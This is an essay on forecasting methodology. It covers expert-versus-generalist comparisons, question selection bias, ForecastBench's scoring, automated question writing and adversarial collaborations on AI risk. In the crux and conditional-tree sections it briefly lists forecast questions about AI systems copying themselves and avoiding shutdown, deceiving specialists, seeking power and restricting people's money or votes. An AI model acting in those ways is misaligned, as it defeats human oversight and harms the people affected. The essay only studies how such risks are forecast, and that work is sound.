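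Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee better forecasts, as the forecasts of the specialists on national borders showed. The panel's organisers also narrow the gap between experts and generalists by showing everyone background information and past figures. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the median expert, which may make up for some unfamiliarity with the subject.

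The choice of thresholds could affect the comparison because question writers tend to ask about results they find uncertain. Suppose expert writers set a threshold at a test score that experts think AI is equally likely to reach or miss. The experts forecast 50% and get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If the generalists expect a result one standard deviation lower, they forecast about 16%. Their Brier score is about 0.03 if AI misses the threshold and 0.71 if it reaches it.

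By the break-even formula, the experts outscore the generalists only if AI reaches more than about a third of such thresholds. Setting thresholds at the experts' median therefore protects the experts from very bad scores, but they can still score worse than the generalists.

The same habit could work against expert authors in another way. If experts are 95% sure that something will happen, they may think it too obvious to ask about. Generalists might give it only 60%, and if it happened, the experts would lead by about 0.16, which is more than they gained on the Olympiad question. By choosing questions they find interesting, experts may leave out some on which their knowledge would help most. This is a conjecture, but it is as well supported as the more common suspicion that authors favour their own side.

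Question writers can also leave out outcomes they don't expect. The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would choose each as the best match. Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the organisers for giving no option to people who thought none of the three fitted.

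Even the slow scenario has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some modern homes. The critique *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* compares this with a Metaculus question on general household robots. The estimate there was mid-2032, although that question had more detailed conditions. Some forecasters could reasonably have expected less progress than the slow scenario describes.

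One of the panel's organisers replied that "best match" lets the slow option cover anything slower, that panellists could be trusted to understand this, and that other questions handled extreme outcomes better. This mostly answers the worry about scores. If progress is slower than "slow", the panel will presumably vote for "slow", and forecasters who expected this will score well. But they will score no better than those who expected the slow scenario exactly as written, so they get no credit for having been closer to the truth.

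The question about barriers to adoption is more lopsided, because it covers only factors that will have slowed adoption compared with what people expected in 2025. The first three surveys have no question about what might have sped it up. Forecasters who expect rapid adoption can still say so indirectly, by predicting that few experts will blame any of the barriers.

### The organisers' case for their questions

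The panel's organisers say they choose questions that matter to policymakers, and one of them has argued that the most useful questions are those whose answers would change people's minds. These are good reasons to ask about jobs and electricity rather than random AI topics, but weaker reasons to treat the results as a fair comparison between experts and generalists, because the questions that matter most to a government may still suit one group better.

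The case for resolvable questions is stronger. Murphy and colleagues point out that when a question is ambiguous, people with opposite views can each claim to have been right. Fixing the conditions in advance also prevents question writers from reinterpreting a question once they see which way it is going. IST adds that having to be precise can expose the assumptions behind a policymaker's view.

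Outside review helps but doesn't catch every problem. If good data aren't available for one of the panel's factual questions, the organisers plan to consult at least three experts from outside the panel. They vetted their questions extensively but still dropped the one about schools. They also showed forecasters a total of 4.53 million blue-collar jobs for 2024 when the correct figure was 4.18 million. The growth rate beside it, 2.67%, was right, but anyone who calculated growth from the totals would have got 11.3%. A mistake like that penalises people who check the arithmetic, whether they are experts or generalists.

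### Comparing scores by author

Sharing a background with the question writers doesn't prove that the experts gained from it. To find out, researchers would need to score experts and generalists on questions written by each group and see whether the experts did relatively better on the expert-written questions. Both sets would have to cover similar topics and dates, or differences between topics could look like an effect of who wrote the questions. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

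Murphy and colleagues checked whether the panel's forecasts depended on ties to effective altruism. They counted experts as affiliated if they had funding, professional or personal links to the movement, or if their work focused on AI safety. By this broad definition, 28% of the experts who responded were affiliated, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving the affiliated experts less weight made no meaningful difference to the overall forecasts.

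That is mildly reassuring, but the check couldn't have detected much, because the reweighting cut the affiliated experts' share only from 28% to 12%. Even if their average forecast had been 10 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the overall average would have fallen by only 1.6 points. The check also covered only what people forecast, not how accurate they were on questions from different authors.

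A proper test would need far more questions than the panel's first three surveys contain. Suppose the gap between the groups varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.16, as in the earlier example with forecasts of 10% and 30%. To detect a difference of 0.05 in that gap between questions written by experts and questions written by generalists, researchers would need about 80 independent questions from each group. The panel may eventually ask enough, but the organisers would have to record who proposed each question and recruit generalists to write a good share of them.

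## Random and balanced question sets

When organisers pick every question by hand, nobody can tell how much their choices affected the result. One remedy is to draw the questions at random from a larger collection. Psychologists tried this decades ago in studies of overconfidence, and it changed their results considerably.

### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

From the 1970s, many experimenters asked people general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities is larger, and asked how sure they were of each answer. People were usually surer than their accuracy justified. But the experimenters had chosen the questions and may have preferred ones with surprising answers.

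The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that human judgement is adapted to the environment in which people use it, so experiments should reproduce that environment. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe his method, "representative design", as drawing material at random from the environment or constructing material that keeps the environment's properties. To study how people judge size, Brunswik had a graduate student interrupted at random during her day, indoors and outdoors. According to Hoffrage and Hertwig, she picked whatever was most conspicuous to her each time, so the experimenter didn't choose the objects.

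Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, applied this idea to overconfidence. They proposed that people who don't know which of two cities is larger rely on a clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. Their confidence matches how often the clue has been right in their experience. If it is right for 80% of all pairs of cities, they will be 80% sure. But an experimenter who prefers questions with surprising answers might pick pairs for which the clue is right only 60% of the time. People would then look overconfident by 20 percentage points, even though they had correctly judged how reliable the clue is in general.

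To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 large West German cities at random and asked about every possible pair, which gave 300 questions. The same participants answered 50 general-knowledge questions of the usual hand-picked kind. On the hand-picked questions, their average confidence was 66.7% but only 52.9% of their answers were correct, an overconfidence of nearly 14 points. On the city pairs, their average confidence was 70.8% and 71.7% of their answers were correct, so the overconfidence disappeared.

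But the hand-picked questions were also much harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions. Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) reports an experiment in which participants judged which of two randomly drawn American states had the larger population, the higher voter turnout or the higher rate of high-school graduation. Despite the random selection, participants were overconfident on all three, by about 7 points on population and about 16 on graduation, where they did no better than chance. Harvey (1997) likewise concluded that some overconfidence remains when the questions are representative.

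The largest comparison, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), reviewed 130 sets of data. People were overconfident by about 9 points on average in the 95 sets with hand-picked questions, and by about 1 point in the 35 with representative questions. The difference remained among sets of similar difficulty, so difficulty can't fully explain it. Researchers chose their own methods, so the two kinds of study may also have differed in other ways. Even so, the choice of questions probably accounted for much of the overconfidence in the hand-picked sets.

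Griffin and Tversky drew the states at random but chose the three subjects themselves, and overconfidence more than doubled from one subject to another. Even when the questions on a subject are drawn at random, the choice of subject can affect how much overconfidence a study finds.

All of these studies measured calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. None compared experts with generalists, so they don't show whether hand-picked questions about AI would favour one group over the other. But their results suggest that the choice of questions can have more than a small effect on conclusions about judgement.

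### How ForecastBench draws its questions

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with people, is the best-known attempt to sample forecasting questions at random. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank of 6,435 questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Manifold. The other five are datasets, from which a program generates questions using fixed templates. One template produces questions about whether the number of protests in a country will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

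Every two weeks, the program draws a new question set for AI systems. In the first version, the set had 1,000 questions, and the organisers drew 200 of them for people to answer. Superforecasters and members of the public forecast these 200 in July 2024, and the superforecasters beat the best AI system of the time.

The organisers drew questions at random within each source but decided how many each source would contribute. About half of the bank came from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, so a simple random draw would have produced a set dominated by riots and demonstrations. The organisers instead aimed for equal numbers from each source, or about 22 of the 200 questions, and then for an even spread of subjects within each source. Because the bank held 3,220 questions from ACLED and only 18 from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a RAND question was far more likely to be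 drawn than an ACLED one.

ForecastBench's scoring also weights the questions. It averages the market questions and the dataset questions separately, then gives the two averages equal weight. By August 2026 the superforecasters had scores on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, counting each date as a separate question. One market question therefore affected their overall score about as much as nine dataset questions did.

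The mix also changes as questions resolve. Each dataset question in ForecastBench has eight forecast dates, from a week to ten years ahead, which helps separate the effect of time from the effect of subject. But two years after the superforecasters answered, only the dates up to one year ahead had arrived, so their score on dataset questions included no forecasts for three, five or ten years ahead.

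For market questions that haven't resolved, the original design offered a provisional score, the squared distance from the site's latest crowd forecast. This avoids the bias of counting only the events that happen early. But it rewards agreement with the crowd, so a group that was right to disagree would get no credit until the question resolved.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

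The 2024 superforecasters and the newest AI systems have never answered the same questions. ForecastBench handles this by adjusting scores for difficulty. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model of roughly this form:

score = forecaster's general accuracy + question's difficulty + remainder

The model estimates the first two terms from all the forecasts together. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the market's score is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, and subtracting the market's score gives an adjusted score of −0.05.

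On dataset questions, the method compares two forecasters with no questions in common through others who share questions with both. In a hypothetical example where lower scores are better, an older AI model scores 0.12 on a set where the superforecasters score 0.10. On a later set, the older model scores 0.18 and a newer one scores 0.15. The newer model is 0.03 better than the older one, which was 0.02 worse than the superforecasters, so the method estimates that the newer model is 0.01 better than the superforecasters.

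The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the older model is about equally good, relative to the others, on both sets. If the second set covered subjects the older model was unusually bad at, and it would otherwise have scored 0.16, then the newer model is really only 0.01 better than the older one and 0.01 worse than the superforecasters.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best AI model on the leaderboard. The two had no questions in common, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was entirely an extrapolation through other models.

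The choice of questions became a public dispute in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, quoted the institute's confirmation that the newer models and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions, and called for a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the human forecasts were a single snapshot from 2024.

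The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute had already listed most of these limits. In its July announcement, it said that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and that overlapping margins of error are more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

The institute tested how much the lack of overlap matters by applying its method to simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis that nobody has formally reviewed, reports that the adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had drawn a favourable mix of market questions. The average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market is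 unsure, and this effect is about twice as large as the superforecasters' whole lead over the market, but it is much smaller among strong forecasters. Correcting for the mix improved the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006.

That is reassuring about one property of the questions, the market's certainty. But superforecasters could still be relatively better at forecasting wars than sports, for example, and the two sets could have contained different shares of each.

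The analysis also found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench now reports a "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Before converting adjusted scores to this scale, the program adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, and newer questions had raised that average.

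Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by comparing AI bots with professional forecasters only on questions that both answered. The choice of questions can greatly affect the results. In its 2024 tournament, one bot ranked 40th among the bots over all its questions but first in the comparison with the professionals. One reason was a question about a music award, where the bot gave a 1% chance to an outcome that then happened. That question didn't count in the comparison because the professionals hadn't forecast it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest of these comparisons, the professionals led a team of ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance.

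A study that surveyed AI experts one year and generalists the next would have the same problem as these contests between people and AI systems. Experts and generalists have also disagreed about ForecastBench itself. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked when AI would beat the 2024 superforecasters on this benchmark, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Some of the superforecasters explained that the old baseline and the many data-heavy questions would make an early AI win more likely. If the superforecasters' date proves closer, it may be partly because they understood how the question set was made.

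### Writing questions automatically

Drawing questions at random requires a large stock of them, and careful questions take a long time to write. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write and resolve questions. The researchers work at FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting tools.

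The process starts from short texts that supply a subject. The test run used 2,500 of them, mostly recent news articles, along with 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. An AI agent with web access read each text and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another added precise conditions, giving 14,073 questions. Further agents judged whether each question was worthwhile, whether it was ambiguous and whether another agent could resolve it. Keeping only questions with the top rating on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499, or about one in nine.

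Bosse and colleagues paid experienced forecasters to review 149 of the questions that survived this heavy filtering. The reviewers accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Three copies of one AI model resolved each question by looking up the answer, and a second model broke ties. An expert checked 100 results by hand and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have been cancelled because their data sources had published nothing usable. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of the questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

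The system was poor at identifying questions that should be cancelled, though. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions should be cancelled, and the system had cancelled only one of those. It cancelled five of the full set of 1,499. If 3% of the full set should have been cancelled, or about 45 questions, then the system wrongly gave answers to around 40 of them.

Resolution errors of this kind hurt confident forecasters most. Suppose one group gives an event a 3% chance, another gives it 15%, and it doesn't happen. The first group scores better by about 0.02. If the system wrongly records that the event happened, the first group scores worse by about 0.22, which cancels its lead on ten such questions. The expert found only one false "yes" in the sample, so the effect on this set was probably modest.

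The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so checking the full set by hand would take about 325 hours. A sensible compromise would be to check only the questions on which the experts and generalists disagreed most, because the others hardly affect the comparison.

The filters also change what kinds of questions the set represents. The system kept only questions that one AI agent expected another to be able to resolve, and all of them were due within about three months, by the end of 2025. The largest topics were regulation, American government and the economy. Bosse and colleagues say that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology, and none of their twelve topic labels is AI. Generating questions from technical papers, company filings and labour statistics instead could produce AI questions, but strictly filtering out questions that are hard to resolve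 might well remove more about adoption than about benchmarks, because benchmark scores are easier to look up.

### Building a balanced set

A study of AI experts and generalists could combine random drawing with a deliberate mix of questions. Its organisers would first define the population of questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues had a complete list of large cities to work from, but nobody has a complete list of questions about the future of AI, so the organisers would have to assemble one. They should publish this list, which might include every public benchmark that still receives new scores, every official statistic on AI use or on employment in certain jobs, and every question submitted by a group of civil servants.

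Next they would divide the list by question type and time to resolution. If 80% of the questions were about benchmarks, a simple random draw of 160 would include only about 32 on anything else. Drawing a fixed number from each part prevents that. The numbers in this table are invented, and the weights are ones a labour ministry might choose.

| Part of the list | Questions drawn | Weight |
|---|---|---|
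| Benchmarks, due within a year | 40 | 10% |
| Benchmarks, due in one to three years | 40 | 10% |
| Adoption and jobs, due within a year | 40 | 30% |
| Adoption and jobs, due in one to three years | 40 | 50% |

A random number generator would then pick the questions within each part. A rule should also set any thresholds, as in ForecastBench's templates, because a question writer who chooses them by judgement can reintroduce the bias that random selection removed. Both groups would forecast during the same few weeks. If 160 questions are too many for one person, each participant could answer a random ten from each part, so that every question still gets forecasts from both groups.

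The organisers would publish the weights before anyone forecasts. Metaculus points out that once results are known, people can usually find a scoring method that supports the outcome they prefer. In a later comparison of bots and professionals on 96 weighted questions, Metaculus used a method it had set out before the resolutions were known.

Each part should get its own published result, along with its uncertainty. If w is a part's weight, s is the standard deviation of the gap between the groups from question to question, and n is the number of questions in the part, then the standard error of the overall gap is

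√(w₁²s₁²/n₁ + w₂²s₂²/n₂ + …)

If the questions are independent and the standard deviation is 0.16, as in the earlier invented example, the standard error is about 0.025 for each part and 0.015 for the whole set. That is small enough to detect a gap of 0.06 within one part, but detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 250 questions in that part. Drawing questions in proportion to the weights would reduce the overall standard error to 0.013, but it would leave only 16 questions in each benchmark part, too few for readers who care mainly about benchmarks.

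Separate results also help while the study is still running. After a year, when only the short-range questions have resolved, the organisers can report short-range results instead of presenting an early average as final.

Some questions will have to be cancelled, and the organisers should publish those too, with the forecasts and the reason for each cancellation. If they cancelled 4 of the 80 benchmark questions and 24 of the 80 adoption questions, benchmarks would rise from half of the set to 58%. Fixed weights stop this shift from directly changing the overall result, but they can't correct the bias if the surviving adoption questions are the ones about things that are easy to measure. Publishing the cancelled forecasts would at least let readers see whether the groups had disagreed more on those questions than on the rest.

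### What a random draw can't fix

Drawing questions at random from a biased collection preserves the bias. ForecastBench takes its market questions from sites where users decide what to ask, and it prioritizes heavily traded questions, so a topic that interests few traders is unlikely to enter the question bank. Using several unrelated sources reduces this problem, as does comparing the questions with the subjects that governments and companies ask about, but neither method would reveal a subject that everybody had overlooked.

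Random sampling also can't make one period typical of another. Koriat (2018) warns that a representative sample can still mislead, because reality may be lopsided on the point that researchers want to study. Even a random set of questions about language-model benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, when scores exceeded most forecasts, would probably have favoured whichever group expected more progress. Researchers would need to draw questions repeatedly over several years to separate a group's skill from its luck with the period.

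Random questions can also be trivial. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) complain that ForecastBench asks about chess players' ratings and that Metaculus's tournament for bots asks about podcast rankings. They built their own set of 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. Their AI system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it did slightly worse than the market on the new set. Because the system was compared with superforecasters in one test and the market in the other, the results don't show exactly how much the questions mattered.

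Good Judgment collects its topics from decision makers and argues that forecasting otherwise risks becoming a parlour game. This is a fair criticism of a set full of questions about chess ratings, but it applies to the pool of questions, not to drawing from it at random. Organisers could ask officials for 500 questions and draw 160 at random. The questions would then matter to somebody, and neither the officials nor the organisers could choose which of the 500 were used.

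Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional questions, such as what would happen if a policy were adopted, which officials often want answered. The Forecasting Research Institute found in an earlier test that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). The ranking of experts and generalists might also reverse on these questions, and a random draw of ordinary questions couldn't detect that reversal.

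Someone must still choose the weights, because no statistical method can, but the organisers don't have to choose one set for everyone. Before the forecasting starts, a labour ministry and a security agency could each register their own weights, and the study could publish a result for both. Using the invented leads from earlier (0.06 for the experts on benchmarks, 0.02 for the generalists on adoption) and the weights in the table, the ministry would find the generalists ahead by 0.004, which is too small a lead to be conclusive with 160 questions. An agency that gave benchmarks 80% of the weight would find the experts ahead by 0.044, about three times the standard error.

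## Questions chosen because the two sides disagree

A random sample from a broad list of questions will include many on which AI experts and generalists give almost the same probability. These questions help measure how accurate both groups are, but they add little to the measured difference in accuracy between them. Organisers who mainly want to know which group is better could look for questions on which the groups disagree.

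### How many disagreements it takes

Suppose one group's probability, a, is correct and the other group gives b. The first group's expected Brier score is then better by (a − b)² on each question. If a is 10%, this advantage is 0.04 when b is 30% and 0.0025, or one-sixteenth as much, when b is 15%.

Luck may hide a lead of this size. By the identity behind the break-even share, the first group's lead on one question is (b − a)(a + b − 2X), where X is again 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Only X is uncertain, and its standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)). The lead therefore has a standard deviation of 2|a − b|√(a(1 − a)), and dividing that by √n gives the standard error over n independent questions. The expected lead equals two standard errors when

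n = 16a(1 − a) ÷ (a − b)²

When a is 10%, the numerator of this fraction is 1.44. It takes 1.44 ÷ 0.04 = 36 questions to show that a rival who forecasts 30% is less accurate, and 1.44 ÷ 0.0025 = 576 questions if the rival forecasts 15%.

Two standard errors is a modest requirement. With 36 questions, the rival finishes ahead about 2% of the time, when eight or more of the events occur instead of the expected three or four. The better group's lead will exceed two standard errors in only about half of these studies. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead, organisers would need about 70 questions.

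Adding questions on which the groups agree provides no more evidence about which group is better. If the organisers used such questions to expand the study from the original 36 questions to 360, the average lead and its standard error would both fall to a tenth of their size, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

### Agreement in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had this problem. In a post written with the institute, Morris acknowledges that experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-run questions, although they disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were supposed to predict. If people who fear a catastrophe by 2100 expect the same things by 2030 as people who don't, what happens by then can't show who is right.

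Some questions divided the groups. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. But the institute's researchers had chosen the tournament's questions themselves, with only informal comments from experts. In a follow-up project, they instead asked the people who disagreed to find the questions.

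### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

The follow-up, in April and May 2023, was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

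Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

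The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two camps debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions, usually due to resolve by 2030, whose answers would on average move their estimates of the long-run risk the most. Because this average takes into account how likely each answer is, an event that would greatly raise the sceptics' estimates makes a poor crux if they are almost sure it won't happen.

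Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions and asked all participants to spend about ten minutes on each. Participants estimated how likely the event in the question was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Either answer could bring the camps closer. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but expected real demonstrations to change their minds, so a "yes" would worry them, while a "no" would reassure the concerned participants because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should shrink the gap by about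 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The camps' other leading cruxes mostly differed. The concerned participants expected to learn most from questions about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics expected to learn most from questions about lethal technologies and about AI systems harmfully seeking power. Both camps would also learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although questions about them are common in other studies.

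The cruxes explained so little of the gap partly because the two groups disagreed mainly about later events. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

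A forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also believe that an event they give a 10% chance would raise it above 1%. So if an event would greatly raise a sceptic's estimate, the sceptic must think that event unlikely.

When these questions resolve, researchers can compare the accuracy of the sceptical and concerned camps, but those camps don't quite correspond to generalists and experts. Two of the sceptics were experts, and several concerned participants had strong public forecasting records.

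### How conditional trees measure a question's value

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews to look for informative questions. A conditional tree is a branching diagram of events, each of which makes a final outcome more or less likely. Here the outcome was AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance of the final outcome. They then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best event, gave a new estimate supposing it had happened, and did the same for two later dates. Few experts had much practice writing questions with exact conditions, so a separate team turned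 the interviewees' ideas into 75 such questions.

The value of information is how much learning a question's answer would change a forecaster's belief, on average. If p is the forecaster's present probability of extinction and q is the probability after learning an answer, McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of the change as

D = q ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

They average D over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. They then divide by the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The result is a percentage of the maximum, which makes it fairer to compare someone who starts at 0.1% with someone who starts at 20%.

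For example, one superforecaster was asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would stop large numbers of people in some country from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online or getting certain housing or jobs. The forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For the probability-weighted average to stay at 0.1%, a "no" must lower the estimate to about 0.05%.

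| Answer | Probability | New estimate | D | Probability × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5% | 10% | 0.3666 | 0.00183 |
| No | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |

The total is 0.00198 and the maximum is 0.00791, so the question captures 25% of the possible information for this person. The average across the eight superforecasters who rated the question was 3.55%, but it would have been about 0.5% without this forecaster.

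### What each camp found informative

Rating 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so the superforecasters first gave each one about a minute. McCaslin and colleagues chose a short list using these quick ratings and those of five colleagues who stood in for concerned experts. The stand-ins ranked the questions due by 2030 in roughly the opposite order from the real experts later on. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each short-listed question, and 11 concerned experts each answered three or six of them, chosen at random. All eight superforecasters had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration.

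Among the questions that resolve by 2030, both camps gave the highest average rating to the one about AI restricting people's money, votes or movement. They differed much more on questions with later dates. The experts gave their highest rating, 14.7% of the maximum, to whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, which the superforecasters rated at 0.4%. The superforecasters gave their highest, 6.3%, to a disaster by 2050 in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the world responds ineffectively. That average also depended heavily on one person. None of the differences between questions within a camp was statistically significant, so the rankings are tentative.

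For the experts, questions due by 2030 averaged only 0.6% of the maximum, compared with 5.9% for later ones. The questions from which the experts would learn most about extinction therefore can't be used to compare forecasters' accuracy for decades.

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters to rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, though chance could explain that difference. Popular questions about chess-playing language models and AI-made films scored almost zero.

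The comparison somewhat overstates the interview method's advantage. Most of its questions had already been selected for informativeness, partly by the same superforecasters, while McCaslin and colleagues picked the platform questions mainly for their number of users. Without the one extreme answer about restrictions on people's lives, the ratio would fall to about six by a rough calculation. Users of forecasting sites also mostly choose questions that interest them in their own right, not as evidence about the risk of extinction.

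The ratings also depend on which final outcome interviewees are asked about. If McCaslin and colleagues had asked about unemployment in 2050, the same method might have put questions about hiring near the top.

### An informative question may not divide the forecasts

A question is a good crux if its answer would change someone's view of a larger matter, and it is good for comparing accuracy if the groups' forecasts of the answer differ. The table compares these two qualities for seven questions due by 2030, using the average forecasts that McCaslin and colleagues report. The squared difference between the groups' forecasts is the expected lead, per question, of whichever group is right.

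| Event | Super-forecasters | Experts | Squared difference | Information for superforecasters | Information for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a costly incident, specialists conclude that a leading AI system was deceptive | 32% | 66% | 0.116 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI restricts many people's money, votes or movement | 16% | 37% | 0.044 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| AI makes purchases by itself on a large scale | 35% | 54% | 0.036 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
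| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 33% | 17% | 0.026 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 39% | 25% | 0.020 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test | 43% | 57% | 0.020 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Countries or companies compete intensely over AI | 39% | 38% | 0.0001 | 0.26% | 0.37% |

The superforecasters would learn almost nothing about extinction from the answer to the question about AI making purchases, but the two groups disagree on it nearly as much as on the question about restrictions on people's lives. If both groups instead gave an event a 30% chance and agreed that it would transform their view of AI risk, the question would be an excellent crux but useless for comparing their accuracy.

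The superforecasters gave the higher probabilities on revenue and pathogens, so a group wouldn't score better on a set like this simply by expecting more to happen. But only four or five experts answered each question, and a few more could easily change these averages. Even with a gap as wide as the one on deception, if the superforecasters' 32% were right, it would take about 30 independent questions to show at two standard errors that the experts' forecasts were wrong.

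### Letting both sides nominate questions

To compare accuracy, researchers could let experts and generalists each propose questions, perhaps 40 per side. Both sides would check every question's conditions and source before anyone forecast, and a neutral umpire would settle disputes about wording. Neither side could reject a topic, because it might reject those on which it expected to do worse. Everyone would forecast privately during the same period, since debating first might remove the disagreements the study needs.

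Agreeing on questions is easier than it sounds under the Brier score, because both sides should expect the same advantage from any given question. If the generalists say 10% and the experts say 30%, each side believes its own figure and so expects to beat the other by 0.04.

Morris proposes that, in future adversarial collaborations, each side should have to show that it understands the other's arguments before replying. A similar step when choosing questions would expose disputes that were only about what a question meant. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study also had to guess what the experts would forecast. Asking each side for such a guess whenever it nominates a question would show whether the sides knew where they disagreed.

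The organisers would then score each side's nominations separately. Suppose the experts led by 0.05 on their own questions and the generalists led by 0.03 on theirs. The combined result would put the experts ahead by 0.01 and hide that each group had done better on the questions it chose. If the experts led on both halves, the generalists would have little reason to blame the choice of questions.

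Separate scoring also lets each side ask about what it considers most important. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that tests on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only peripheral matters. It describes an alternative in which varied experiments each test one theory more directly than the others.

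### Terms that two opponents can accept

Public bets show what people give up to reach agreement. On 30 December 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

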